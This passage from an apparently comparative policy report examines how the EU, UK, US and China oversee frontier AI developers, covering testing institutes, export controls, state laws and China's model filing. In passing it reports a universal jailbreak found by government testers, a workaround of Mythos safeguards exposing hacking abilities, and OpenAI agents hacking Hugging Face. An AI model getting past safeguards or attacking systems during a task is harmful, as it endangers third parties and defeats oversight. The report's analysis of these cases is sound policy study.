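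| Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary documents, then formal replies | Replies under assessment about two months after the requests became public | None imposed | None known |

The AI Office has done best at getting information. It has formal answers from two leading developers about how they contain their models, which none of the data protection or competition cases produced. It is impossible to say how good the answers are, but the follow-up questions in November suggest that the first answers left gaps. The office started promptly and has been slower since. It has not taken any measures, so nobody can yet say whether they would survive an appeal.

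There is also no evidence that enforcement has changed developers' conduct. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they had changed since the incidents, but a company may tighten its testing after a public embarrassment without any pressure from the Commission. A binding commitment under Article 93 would be better evidence, since it would state what the developer had agreed to do and when.

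These first four months support the transfer hypothesis only modestly. The Commission already knew how to write requests for information and run cases, and it sent its first requests within weeks. But the most relevant questions came from new duties and newly hired specialists, and the Commission's long record in competition law did not get it access to Mythos.

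## The EU and the UK: shared law until 2020, different results

The European Commission can now compel frontier developers to cooperate, but no British authority has the legal power to do so on grounds of model safety. Yet until the end of 2020 the UK applied the same data protection, competition and product safety law as the EU's member states, so comparing the two is the closest thing to an experiment on the effect of inherited regimes. If those regimes determined how a jurisdiction oversees frontier AI, the EU's and the UK's oversight should be much more alike.

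### How good an experiment it is

Leaving the EU changed little of the UK's existing law at first. The UK kept the GDPR almost word for word, its competition statute still resembled the EU treaties, and it still accepts the CE mark on many goods. Its regulators were the same organisations with the same staff. Differences in inherited law therefore cannot explain most of the later divergence between the UK and the EU.

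The EU and the UK both had strong regulators, so comparing them can show only that something else was enough to produce different results. Measuring how much strong regulators help would require comparison with a similar jurisdiction that lacked them.

Several things could explain why the EU and the UK got different results. The EU has about 450 million people and the UK fewer than 70 million, so a developer loses much less by staying out of Britain. The UK has Google DeepMind, which gives it more expertise than most countries but also an industry to protect. The EU usually acts by passing laws that apply in every member state, while a British government can do a lot with funding and guidance.

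The split was also not random, and some of the later difference is probably a difference in political preferences that Brexit allowed to grow. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), describes how Boris Johnson's government sought economic benefits from Brexit through more permissive technology rules. The two sides were already moving apart before the UK left. In 2018, the British government agreed with a House of Lords committee that existing sector regulators were best placed to deal with AI, while the Commission set up an expert group whose work fed into the AI Act.

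### The 2023 White Paper

In March 2023, the UK government published a White Paper that asked regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and ways for people to contest decisions. As Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, the principles had no statutory force and regulators got no new enforcement powers. The government expected to require regulators by law to take account of the principles eventually, but gave no date, because it feared that early legal requirements would hold back innovation.

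Britain had made a similar choice before. Ministers first proposed a new regulator for online harms, then gave the job to Ofcom, which already regulated broadcasting and telecoms. Path dependence would predict both this decision and the White Paper.

The regulators got little money for the extra work. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help them develop AI skills and tools, which the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called clearly insufficient. The regulators also started from very different positions. The data protection regulator published a guide to auditing AI in 2019, while the equality regulator produced no AI guidance between 2018 and 2021, according to Roberts and colleagues. In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still referring to a commitment to work with regulators to improve their capabilities (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial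 Intelligence*).

### Banks and frontier AI

The strongest case for relying on existing regulators comes from finance. In 2026 the UK's financial authorities issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience without needing a new law. British banks must already identify the services whose failure would do the most harm, set a limit on how long each can be out of action, and show that they can stay within it. A bank that must keep payments running through a cyberattack has the same duty whether or not the attacker used AI. Supervisors can examine its preparations and order improvements.

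The transfer hypothesis predicts cases like this, in which a rule about disruption that predates ChatGPT covers a new danger and the people who enforce it already know the banks. But a statement is only evidence that the authorities could act quickly, not that banks are now harder to attack, which is difficult to judge from outside.

Regulators would need a newer power to reach the company that trained the model. Since January 2025 the Bank of England and the financial regulators have had powers over suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system, which could include an AI company. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. A designation would cover only the services the company supplies to the financial sector.

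### Are existing regulators enough?

Roberts and colleagues saw advantages in the British approach. The risks of AI depend heavily on its use, and a specialist regulator is well placed to judge that a medical tool deserves more scrutiny than one that manages a warehouse. Regulators can also issue guidance without waiting for a statute, whereas the EU had to revise its draft AI Act to deal with large language models. In May 2024 the committee that criticised the £10 million judged the sectoral approach to be right (Wired-GOV, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*), although it wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' powers proved inadequate.

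The critics say that regulators lack resources, which more money would largely fix. They also say that regulators cannot reach developers. More money would not help there, because guidance depends on the law behind it, and no sector regulator's law covers what a model is capable of before somebody uses it. Roberts and colleagues thought the approach was riskiest for general-purpose systems, which affect many sectors at once. The British cases against AI companies support this. The data protection regulator's action over Snapchat's chatbot put the burden on Snap, and the competition authority left every AI partnership it examined unchanged.

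The argument for relying on existing regulators is therefore fairly good for most uses of AI but weak for frontier models. The British government seems to have reached much the same conclusion within a month of the White Paper.

### The AI Security Institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on the most capable models with £100 million, ten times what it later offered all the regulators together. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, when Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave it the job of evaluating advanced models, doing research on AI safety and exchanging information with others, but did not make it a regulator.

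The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The technology secretary told MPs that the new name reflected what the team had always focused on, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and that its work did not centre on bias or free speech (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*).

AISI is part of a government department and has no statute of its own. That is largely why the government could set it up in months, and why AISI cannot compel anyone to do anything.

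By October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 100 technical specialists, according to a ministerial statement (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*), while the safety unit of the EU's AI Office had about 40 people that summer. AISI's early recruits included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2025 the institute advertised senior technical jobs at up to £145,000, about half of it a special allowance on top of a civil service salary. Leading companies pay far more, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*) judge that AISI has been effective at bringing top technical people into government.

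AISI's budget is harder to determine. The latest Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million in the last Spending Review (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). AISI's share of that could be anything from a small part to most of it.

AISI gets access to models through agreements. At Bletchley Park, several leading companies accepted that governments should test their models before release. In 2024 MPs found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release testing, and asked the next government to name any company that had refused (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each signed a legally non-binding memorandum with the British government.

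Access then improved. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. By October 2025 the UK institute had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). That was nine months before the AI Office could require access to any model.

### What its findings led to

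Some findings led directly to changes in products. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models went on sale. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that it had restructured its safeguards, instead of patching a single weakness, after British and American government testers found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any request. OpenAI also described fixing weaknesses that AISI had found in its ChatGPT agent.

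This is better evidence of changed conduct than most of the enforcement cases, because the companies themselves gave the finding as their reason. But the companies chose which weaknesses to fix and which to talk about. Jailbreaks are also easy to agree about, since no developer wants them. Developers would find it much harder to accept a finding that a model was too dangerous to release, and AISI has no power to enforce one. In December 2026, AISI found that two OpenAI tools could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours, a result that has no consequences under British law.

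AISI has had more influence on its own government. On 29 November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), sent the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The next day Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs, including a warning that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles for an international agreement. The principles include prompt reporting of incidents by developers, which the AI Act already requires from developers of the most powerful models, and checks by independent experts, which the Act lets the Commission arrange.

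AISI answers to ministers, and Parliament has had some trouble arranging to meet it. In September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI gave evidence on 13 October.

### Seventeen days without new models

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. An official said that the companies were American and that the aim was to secure American systems first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, the second time in a month that it had not submitted a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models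 from UK's AI Security Institute*).

The US reversed its position 17 days later (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*). Though short, the interruption is some of the clearest evidence for the power hypothesis. AISI had the staff, the agreements and a good record with both companies, but it lost early access because another government asked the companies to stop providing it.

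A British law modelled on the AI Office's right of access might not have prevented this, because Anthropic was supplying Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations.

### The promised AI bill

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. After Labour won the election, the King's Speech that July mentioned such legislation but listed no bill. A year later, Ritchie and colleagues found that the government had still not acted, and proposed a flexible regulator that would apply broad principles to the most advanced models.

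According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, ministers were struggling by October 2026 to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. In December the government wanted an international agreement to come before any British AI law, and planned to seek that agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*).

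On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected a legal duty to submit models for independent testing before release. He told the BBC that a country which legislated alone might lose access to the best models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that officials also worry AISI could lose its early access if a new regulator is created. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee investigating AI safety, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

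Reynolds's worry is reasonable for a country of Britain's size, and Meta withheld models from the EU in 2024. But leading developers have kept selling in the EU since the Commission's powers began in August. The autumn's interruption also counts against his argument, because Britain lost access without having passed any law. A narrow duty, such as reporting serious incidents, would be unlikely to drive developers away, because they already accept such a duty in California and the EU.

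Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the opposite case in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to obtain models, require incident reports or halt a release. The committee praised AISI but pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing when a company and a public body disagree about a model's safety.

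The UK's nearest equivalent to an AI bill is now the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates rules on essential services that the UK adopted in 2018 to carry out an EU directive. On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to help it understand how security incidents involving AI happen and stop them from recurring, with the details left to later regulations (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The amendment's reach will depend on the regulations, and the bill had not become law by early December. If the bill passes and Smith is right, Britain's first powers over frontier developers will come from an addition to rules it inherited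 from the EU.

### AISI and the AI Office compared

| Test | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Information obtained | Direct access to more than 30 models by October 2025 | Formal answers on security and containment; no confirmed tests of its own |
| Speed | Often before release; interrupted for 17 days in 2026 | First requests three weeks after its powers began; replies still under assessment in December 2026 |
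| Fate of binding measures | Cannot impose any | None imposed |
| Change by the company | Fixes to safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI | None known |

AISI does better on three of the four tests, partly because it has had almost three more years to work. Its task is also easier, because it offers developers free expert testing and, like the EU's cybersecurity agency, cannot fine them. The AI Office's powers should matter most when a developer refuses to fix something, which has not yet happened in public.

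Inherited regulators contributed little to any of this. AISI got its results by hiring people who knew how to test models, and the Commission got its powers from a new chapter of law. The older British and European regulators had similar statutes and decades of experience, but none of them were testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. This counts against the strong form of the transfer hypothesis.

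The comparison supports a narrower version of the form hypothesis. In 2020 the EU and the UK had the same product safety law, but only the EU built its AI rules on it. Either could have used that law as a model, and political preference and the EU's need for common rules across its market seem to have decided which one did.

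## The United States: agencies, states and voluntary commitments

The US has old and powerful regulators, and most of the leading AI developers are on its territory, so the transfer hypothesis predicts strong oversight of frontier AI there. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion over privacy violations, more than three times what Ireland later fined the same company under the GDPR. Yet as of December 2026, no federal statute requires developers to test a frontier model, report a dangerous incident or seek approval before releasing a model.

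### What federal law requires

General laws bar AI developers, like other companies, from deceiving customers, breaking into computers or exporting controlled technology without a licence. Beyond these laws, most federal oversight of frontier models depends on developers agreeing to it.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a model that is good at biology but poor at hacking could fall outside it. By its own terms, this part of the order gives no authority for mandatory licensing or approval of models.

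The administration finished the framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only companies that might take part were to know the details. A coalition including the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked the president to publish the framework. Until he does, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has followed it.

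### The centre that tests models

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as its British counterpart. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was founded in 1901. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said then that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the president prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI".

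CAISI's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of what the UK's AI Security Institute receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts a loan spread over two years, for a 2026 total of about $15 million, and reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. CAISI does have very good people, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

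OpenAI and Anthropic have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same in May 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*. CAISI also shared the credit for the jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards in 2025. But according to Transformer, the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their main models in the summer of 2026 list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Companies choose what to list, so these documents may understate CAISI's work.

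CAISI has also had trouble staying independent. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, left within months. The Associated Press reported that he resigned, while a letter from the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) cites reports that the White House forced him out. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, and it had not resumed them by November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices.

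Some observers think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention. But losing the public reports seems to matter more, because publishing a bad result is one of the few ways a body without legal powers can put pressure on a developer.

### Export controls on two models

The federal government took its firmest action against a frontier developer ten days after the executive order ruled out mandatory licensing. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the US, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

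Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards that gave access to their full hacking abilities. Two weeks later the department exempted a list of trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases. The department then withdrew the controls altogether.

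This was conversion, the use of an old rule for a new purpose. The letter relied on a 2018 export control statute and on rules about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown considers this unprecedented because the department had told companies in three earlier opinions that remote access to software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued to have the order struck down.

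This letter took two models off the market worldwide on the day it arrived, while Italy's 2023 ban took ChatGPT out of one country. But the department decided without the usual review by other agencies, and an official told Congress that it did not need one (S&P Global (2026)). CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, and Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. Export law would also be a poor basis for dealing with a model that was dangerous in American hands, because it governs who may get hold of a technology.

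### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump described the aim as "tremendous self-policing".

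The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the ones the companies had agreed with its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| What each company committed to | Due |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that checks how safe its models are | End of December 2026 |
| An outside auditor, hired but with no date for the audit | End of December 2026 |
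| A published plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

These are mostly commitments to set things up. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and still be on schedule if the audit took two years, because the commitments set no deadline for finishing one. Financial audits work partly because the law specifies what auditors must check and makes them liable for bad work, but auditors of AI models have no agreed standard to apply.

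A public promise can still have legal consequences, since a company that announces an audit and doesn't arrange one may be deceiving its customers. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell regulators and state attorneys general. The FTC handles deception at federal level. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the dates, so he knows what the companies promised, but he might be reluctant to sue them over an agreement his own task force reached.

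### The FTC's power over deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion after the FTC accused it of breaking such an order.

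The FTC's most distinctive remedy is ordering a company to delete a model, because the company should not keep what it built with illegally obtained data. In 2019 the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from Facebook users' data, and in 2021 it issued a similar order over the photo app Ever. In 2022 it required the company formerly called Weight Watchers to delete algorithms built with children's data. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, agreed to delete the system's data and models and to stop using the technology for surveillance for five years.

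The FTC is not known to have ordered the deletion of a large language model. Its main inquiry into a frontier developer began in July 2023, when it sent OpenAI a long list of questions about false statements by ChatGPT and the data leak that had prompted Italy's ban. The FTC has not announced a result.

The deletion orders began under a Republican chair and continued under Lina Khan, whom President Biden chose, so chairs from both parties have used the remedy. The FTC's attitude to AI tools changed more. In September 2024 it announced five AI cases, including one against Rytr, whose software could write detailed fake reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. In December 2025, after he had become chair, the FTC set the Rytr order aside, following a White House plan that required it to review orders that burdened AI innovation.

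Under Ferguson the FTC has continued to pursue companies that exaggerate what their AI products can do. It also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. But it seems to have given up the idea that a tool can be unlawful because of how customers might misuse it. That idea matters for frontier AI, where misuse by customers is one of the main dangers.

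### California and New York

States have gone further than Congress. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, and two existing offices carry it out. The Office of Emergency Services, known mainly for responding to earthquakes and wildfires, receives reports of critical safety incidents. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts these reports from public records law. The attorney general enforces the act and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for whom the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Both offices must publish annual summaries from 2027.

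The first public accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own published framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The case shows the law's main weakness, which is that each company writes the framework it must follow and so benefits from vague wording.

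California acted much more firmly after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. He accuses it of stonewalling state investigations, among other things (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

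AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and deceptive statements about safety. Both kinds of claim are much older than SB 53. Public nuisance is a common law doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community, and Californian cities and counties have used it against makers of lead paint, in a case that took 19 years to settle. The OpenAI lawsuit gives the transfer hypothesis some support, because an existing office used its existing powers against a leading developer over the safety of its models. The court has yet to rule on whether those powers apply.

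New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The attorney general can sue, and a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, will oversee developers. The act applies from 1 January 2027, so there is no enforcement to assess yet. The choice of department fits the form hypothesis, since legislators needed a new office but still placed it within an existing regulator.

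### The fight over preemption

Congress can preempt, or displace, state law by statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike from a budget bill a ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the FTC to explain when its power over deception overrides state laws that make developers alter their models' truthful answers. The FTC's part of the order would use an old consumer protection power against state regulation.

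An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself, so the Justice Department has to persuade a judge to block it. The department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

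In June, a draft bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan offered a compromise. It would have preempted certain state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would also have authorised $100 million for CAISI and required frontier developers to have a licensed auditor. Most Democrats thought the preemption too broad, and the draft stalled.

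The case for preemption is stronger for laws on hiring software, where fifty different sets of rules would be a real burden, than for frontier AI laws. California's and New York's frontier laws are close enough that a developer can mostly satisfy both with the same framework. Preempting them before Congress has passed anything similar would remove the only American statutes written for frontier models.

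### The four tests applied

| Action | Information obtained | Speed | Fate of binding measures | Change by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC deletion orders, 2019 to 2023 | How companies collected data | Often years | Mostly settled, so not appealed | Deleted data and models, none of them frontier models |
| FTC inquiry into OpenAI | Answers not public | No result after three years | None imposed | None known |
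| CAISI testing | Direct access to models | Often before release | Cannot impose any | Safeguards fixed after joint tests with the UK |
| Export controls on Anthropic | Technical meetings and tests | Models offline the same day | Withdrawn within weeks; customer's lawsuit filed | Two models disabled, then released under agreed conditions |
| White House accord | None yet | First deadlines three months after signing | Voluntary | Promises due from 31 December |
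| California and OpenAI | Disputed; the state alleges stonewalling | Lawsuit about three months after the formal investigation began | No ruling | None known |

The US record is uneven. The government can act faster than any European authority when it wants to, and CAISI has had better access than the EU's AI Office. But no court has upheld a binding measure about the safety of a frontier model. According to Mission Local, members of Congress who asked OpenAI for records after the Hugging Face attack received very little.

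### Why so much capacity goes unused

The lack of a general privacy law probably explains why the US did less about chatbots and personal data, but it explains little about how the country governs frontier risk. A statute like the GDPR would have given the FTC clearer grounds to question OpenAI and the power to fine it for a first violation. But Europe's privacy cases did not deal with dangerous capabilities, and the UK has the GDPR and still cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. California has a privacy statute and a dedicated privacy agency, yet its legislators made other offices responsible for SB 53.

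Political choice explains more, and some of the evidence predates the events of 2026. Lutnick said in 2025 that he did not want safety standards to limit developers. The administration has kept CAISI's budget small and asked Congress not to create a regulator. Yet when officials became alarmed about Anthropic's models, they found a legal power within days. The government has also used its leverage against safeguards, as when the defence secretary labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to loosen its limits on military use (Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*).

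The developers' influence is harder to separate from political choice, because an administration and an industry that both dislike regulation will often want the same thing, but there are clear signs of that influence. Trump was about to sign a stronger version of the June order in May but pulled out hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks objected, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that large developers attended the meeting about the secret testing framework, to the annoyance of smaller ones. A political group funded by investors and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

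But the developers do not all want the same thing. Anthropic supported SB 53 and gave $20 million to a group that favours regulation, and OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. Anthropic also could not stop the government from shutting off its two newest models. The companies' influence seems to explain why federal oversight is voluntary better than it explains how much oversight there is.

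The November 2026 elections will help test these explanations, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress while the agencies stayed the same. From January the new majorities can subpoena companies and officials, and WilmerHale expects them to ask what has happened to CAISI's capacity and independence. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any new statute would still have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. If oversight becomes noticeably stronger in 2027 with the same agencies and still no privacy law, that will be good evidence that politics was the main constraint.

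## China: model filing built on internet content control

Unlike the other three jurisdictions, China requires companies to get a filing number from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before they open a new chatbot to the public. The CAC built this system on a fourth existing regime, the control of what people publish and read online. Data protection, competition and product safety law explain little of the system.

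The CAC is both a state agency and the office of a Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping. This gives it more political weight than most ministries and makes lawsuits against it unlikely.

### One rule on top of another

China has no general AI law. The National People's Congress included one in its plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Instead, the CAC and other agencies have added a regulation for each new technology that worried them, a clear case of layering. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, found that information control was a central goal of each of the first three regulations. Its 2024 follow-up traced the first two to the Party's long-standing concerns about online content, although academics, mid-level officials and technology company researchers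 helped shape the details.

The test for who must file dates from 2018, when the CAC and the police ministry told online services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to assess their own safety. The phrase covers almost any service that lets the public post or discuss things. In March 2022, rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see in a feed, required companies that met the same test to enter their algorithms in a new registry. In January 2023, rules on synthetic media such as deepfakes required companies to use the same registry and to label artificial content.

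The CAC published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, and the final version took effect that August. It reused the 2018 phrase, the registry and the labelling duty. It also required providers to use lawful training data and to uphold "core socialist values", which the CAC already expected of websites. The draft had required generated content to be true and accurate. After companies and scholars objected, the final rules required only effective measures to improve accuracy.

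In September 2025 four agencies turned the labelling duty into detailed rules, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. The rules require a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one that software can read. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026 and mentioned AI in national legislation for the first time. A new article supports AI research and calls for stronger ethics and risk monitoring, but it creates no detailed duties for companies. The same amendments strengthened enforcement of the older duty to remove banned content by raising the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

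Further rules, covering AI companions, took effect in July 2026. They ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for children under 14, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. A draft law on cyberbullying, also from 2026, would give online services further duties to monitor AI content, according to Conventus Law.

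China could have adopted a general AI law, similar to the model laws written by three groups of legal scholars, instead of layering regulations. Each regulation that works tolerably well probably makes a general law less urgent, as path dependence would predict. But in July 2026 the state planning agency said it would speed up work on the law, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

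### How a service gets its number

The generative AI rules apply to services offered to the public in China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. A general chatbot almost always meets the public opinion test, so its provider has to file.

The provider first tests the service or hires a specialist to do it. TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, set the pass marks in requirements that it published in February 2024 and later turned into a national standard. The requirements list 31 risks in five groups: content that violates core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, harm to individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

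| What the provider tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

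The requirement in the last row stops a company from passing with a model that refuses all political questions. The questions the model should answer must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so it has to give acceptable answers on them.

The provider then sends the provincial office of the CAC its results, its bank of test questions and its list of blocked keywords, which must have at least 10,000 entries. Officials also test the model with their own questions. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that one company had failed its first attempt without a clear explanation and had to ask its competitors what to change. If the provincial office is satisfied, the national CAC reviews the case and publishes the service's name and number. The algorithm needs a separate filing with the national CAC, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*,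 call a "dual filing" requirement. An app that only connects to a model already on the CAC's published list can register locally.

Chinese officials call this process "filing", but in practice it works as a licence. The CAC had approved 64 services by the end of 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025). The total reached 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it was 1,245, and another 955 apps had registered locally, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Few of these are frontier models, since only a handful of Chinese companies build them. Foreign companies have to file too. In November 2026 Apple extended its filing for Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in the business outlet Yicai (2026).

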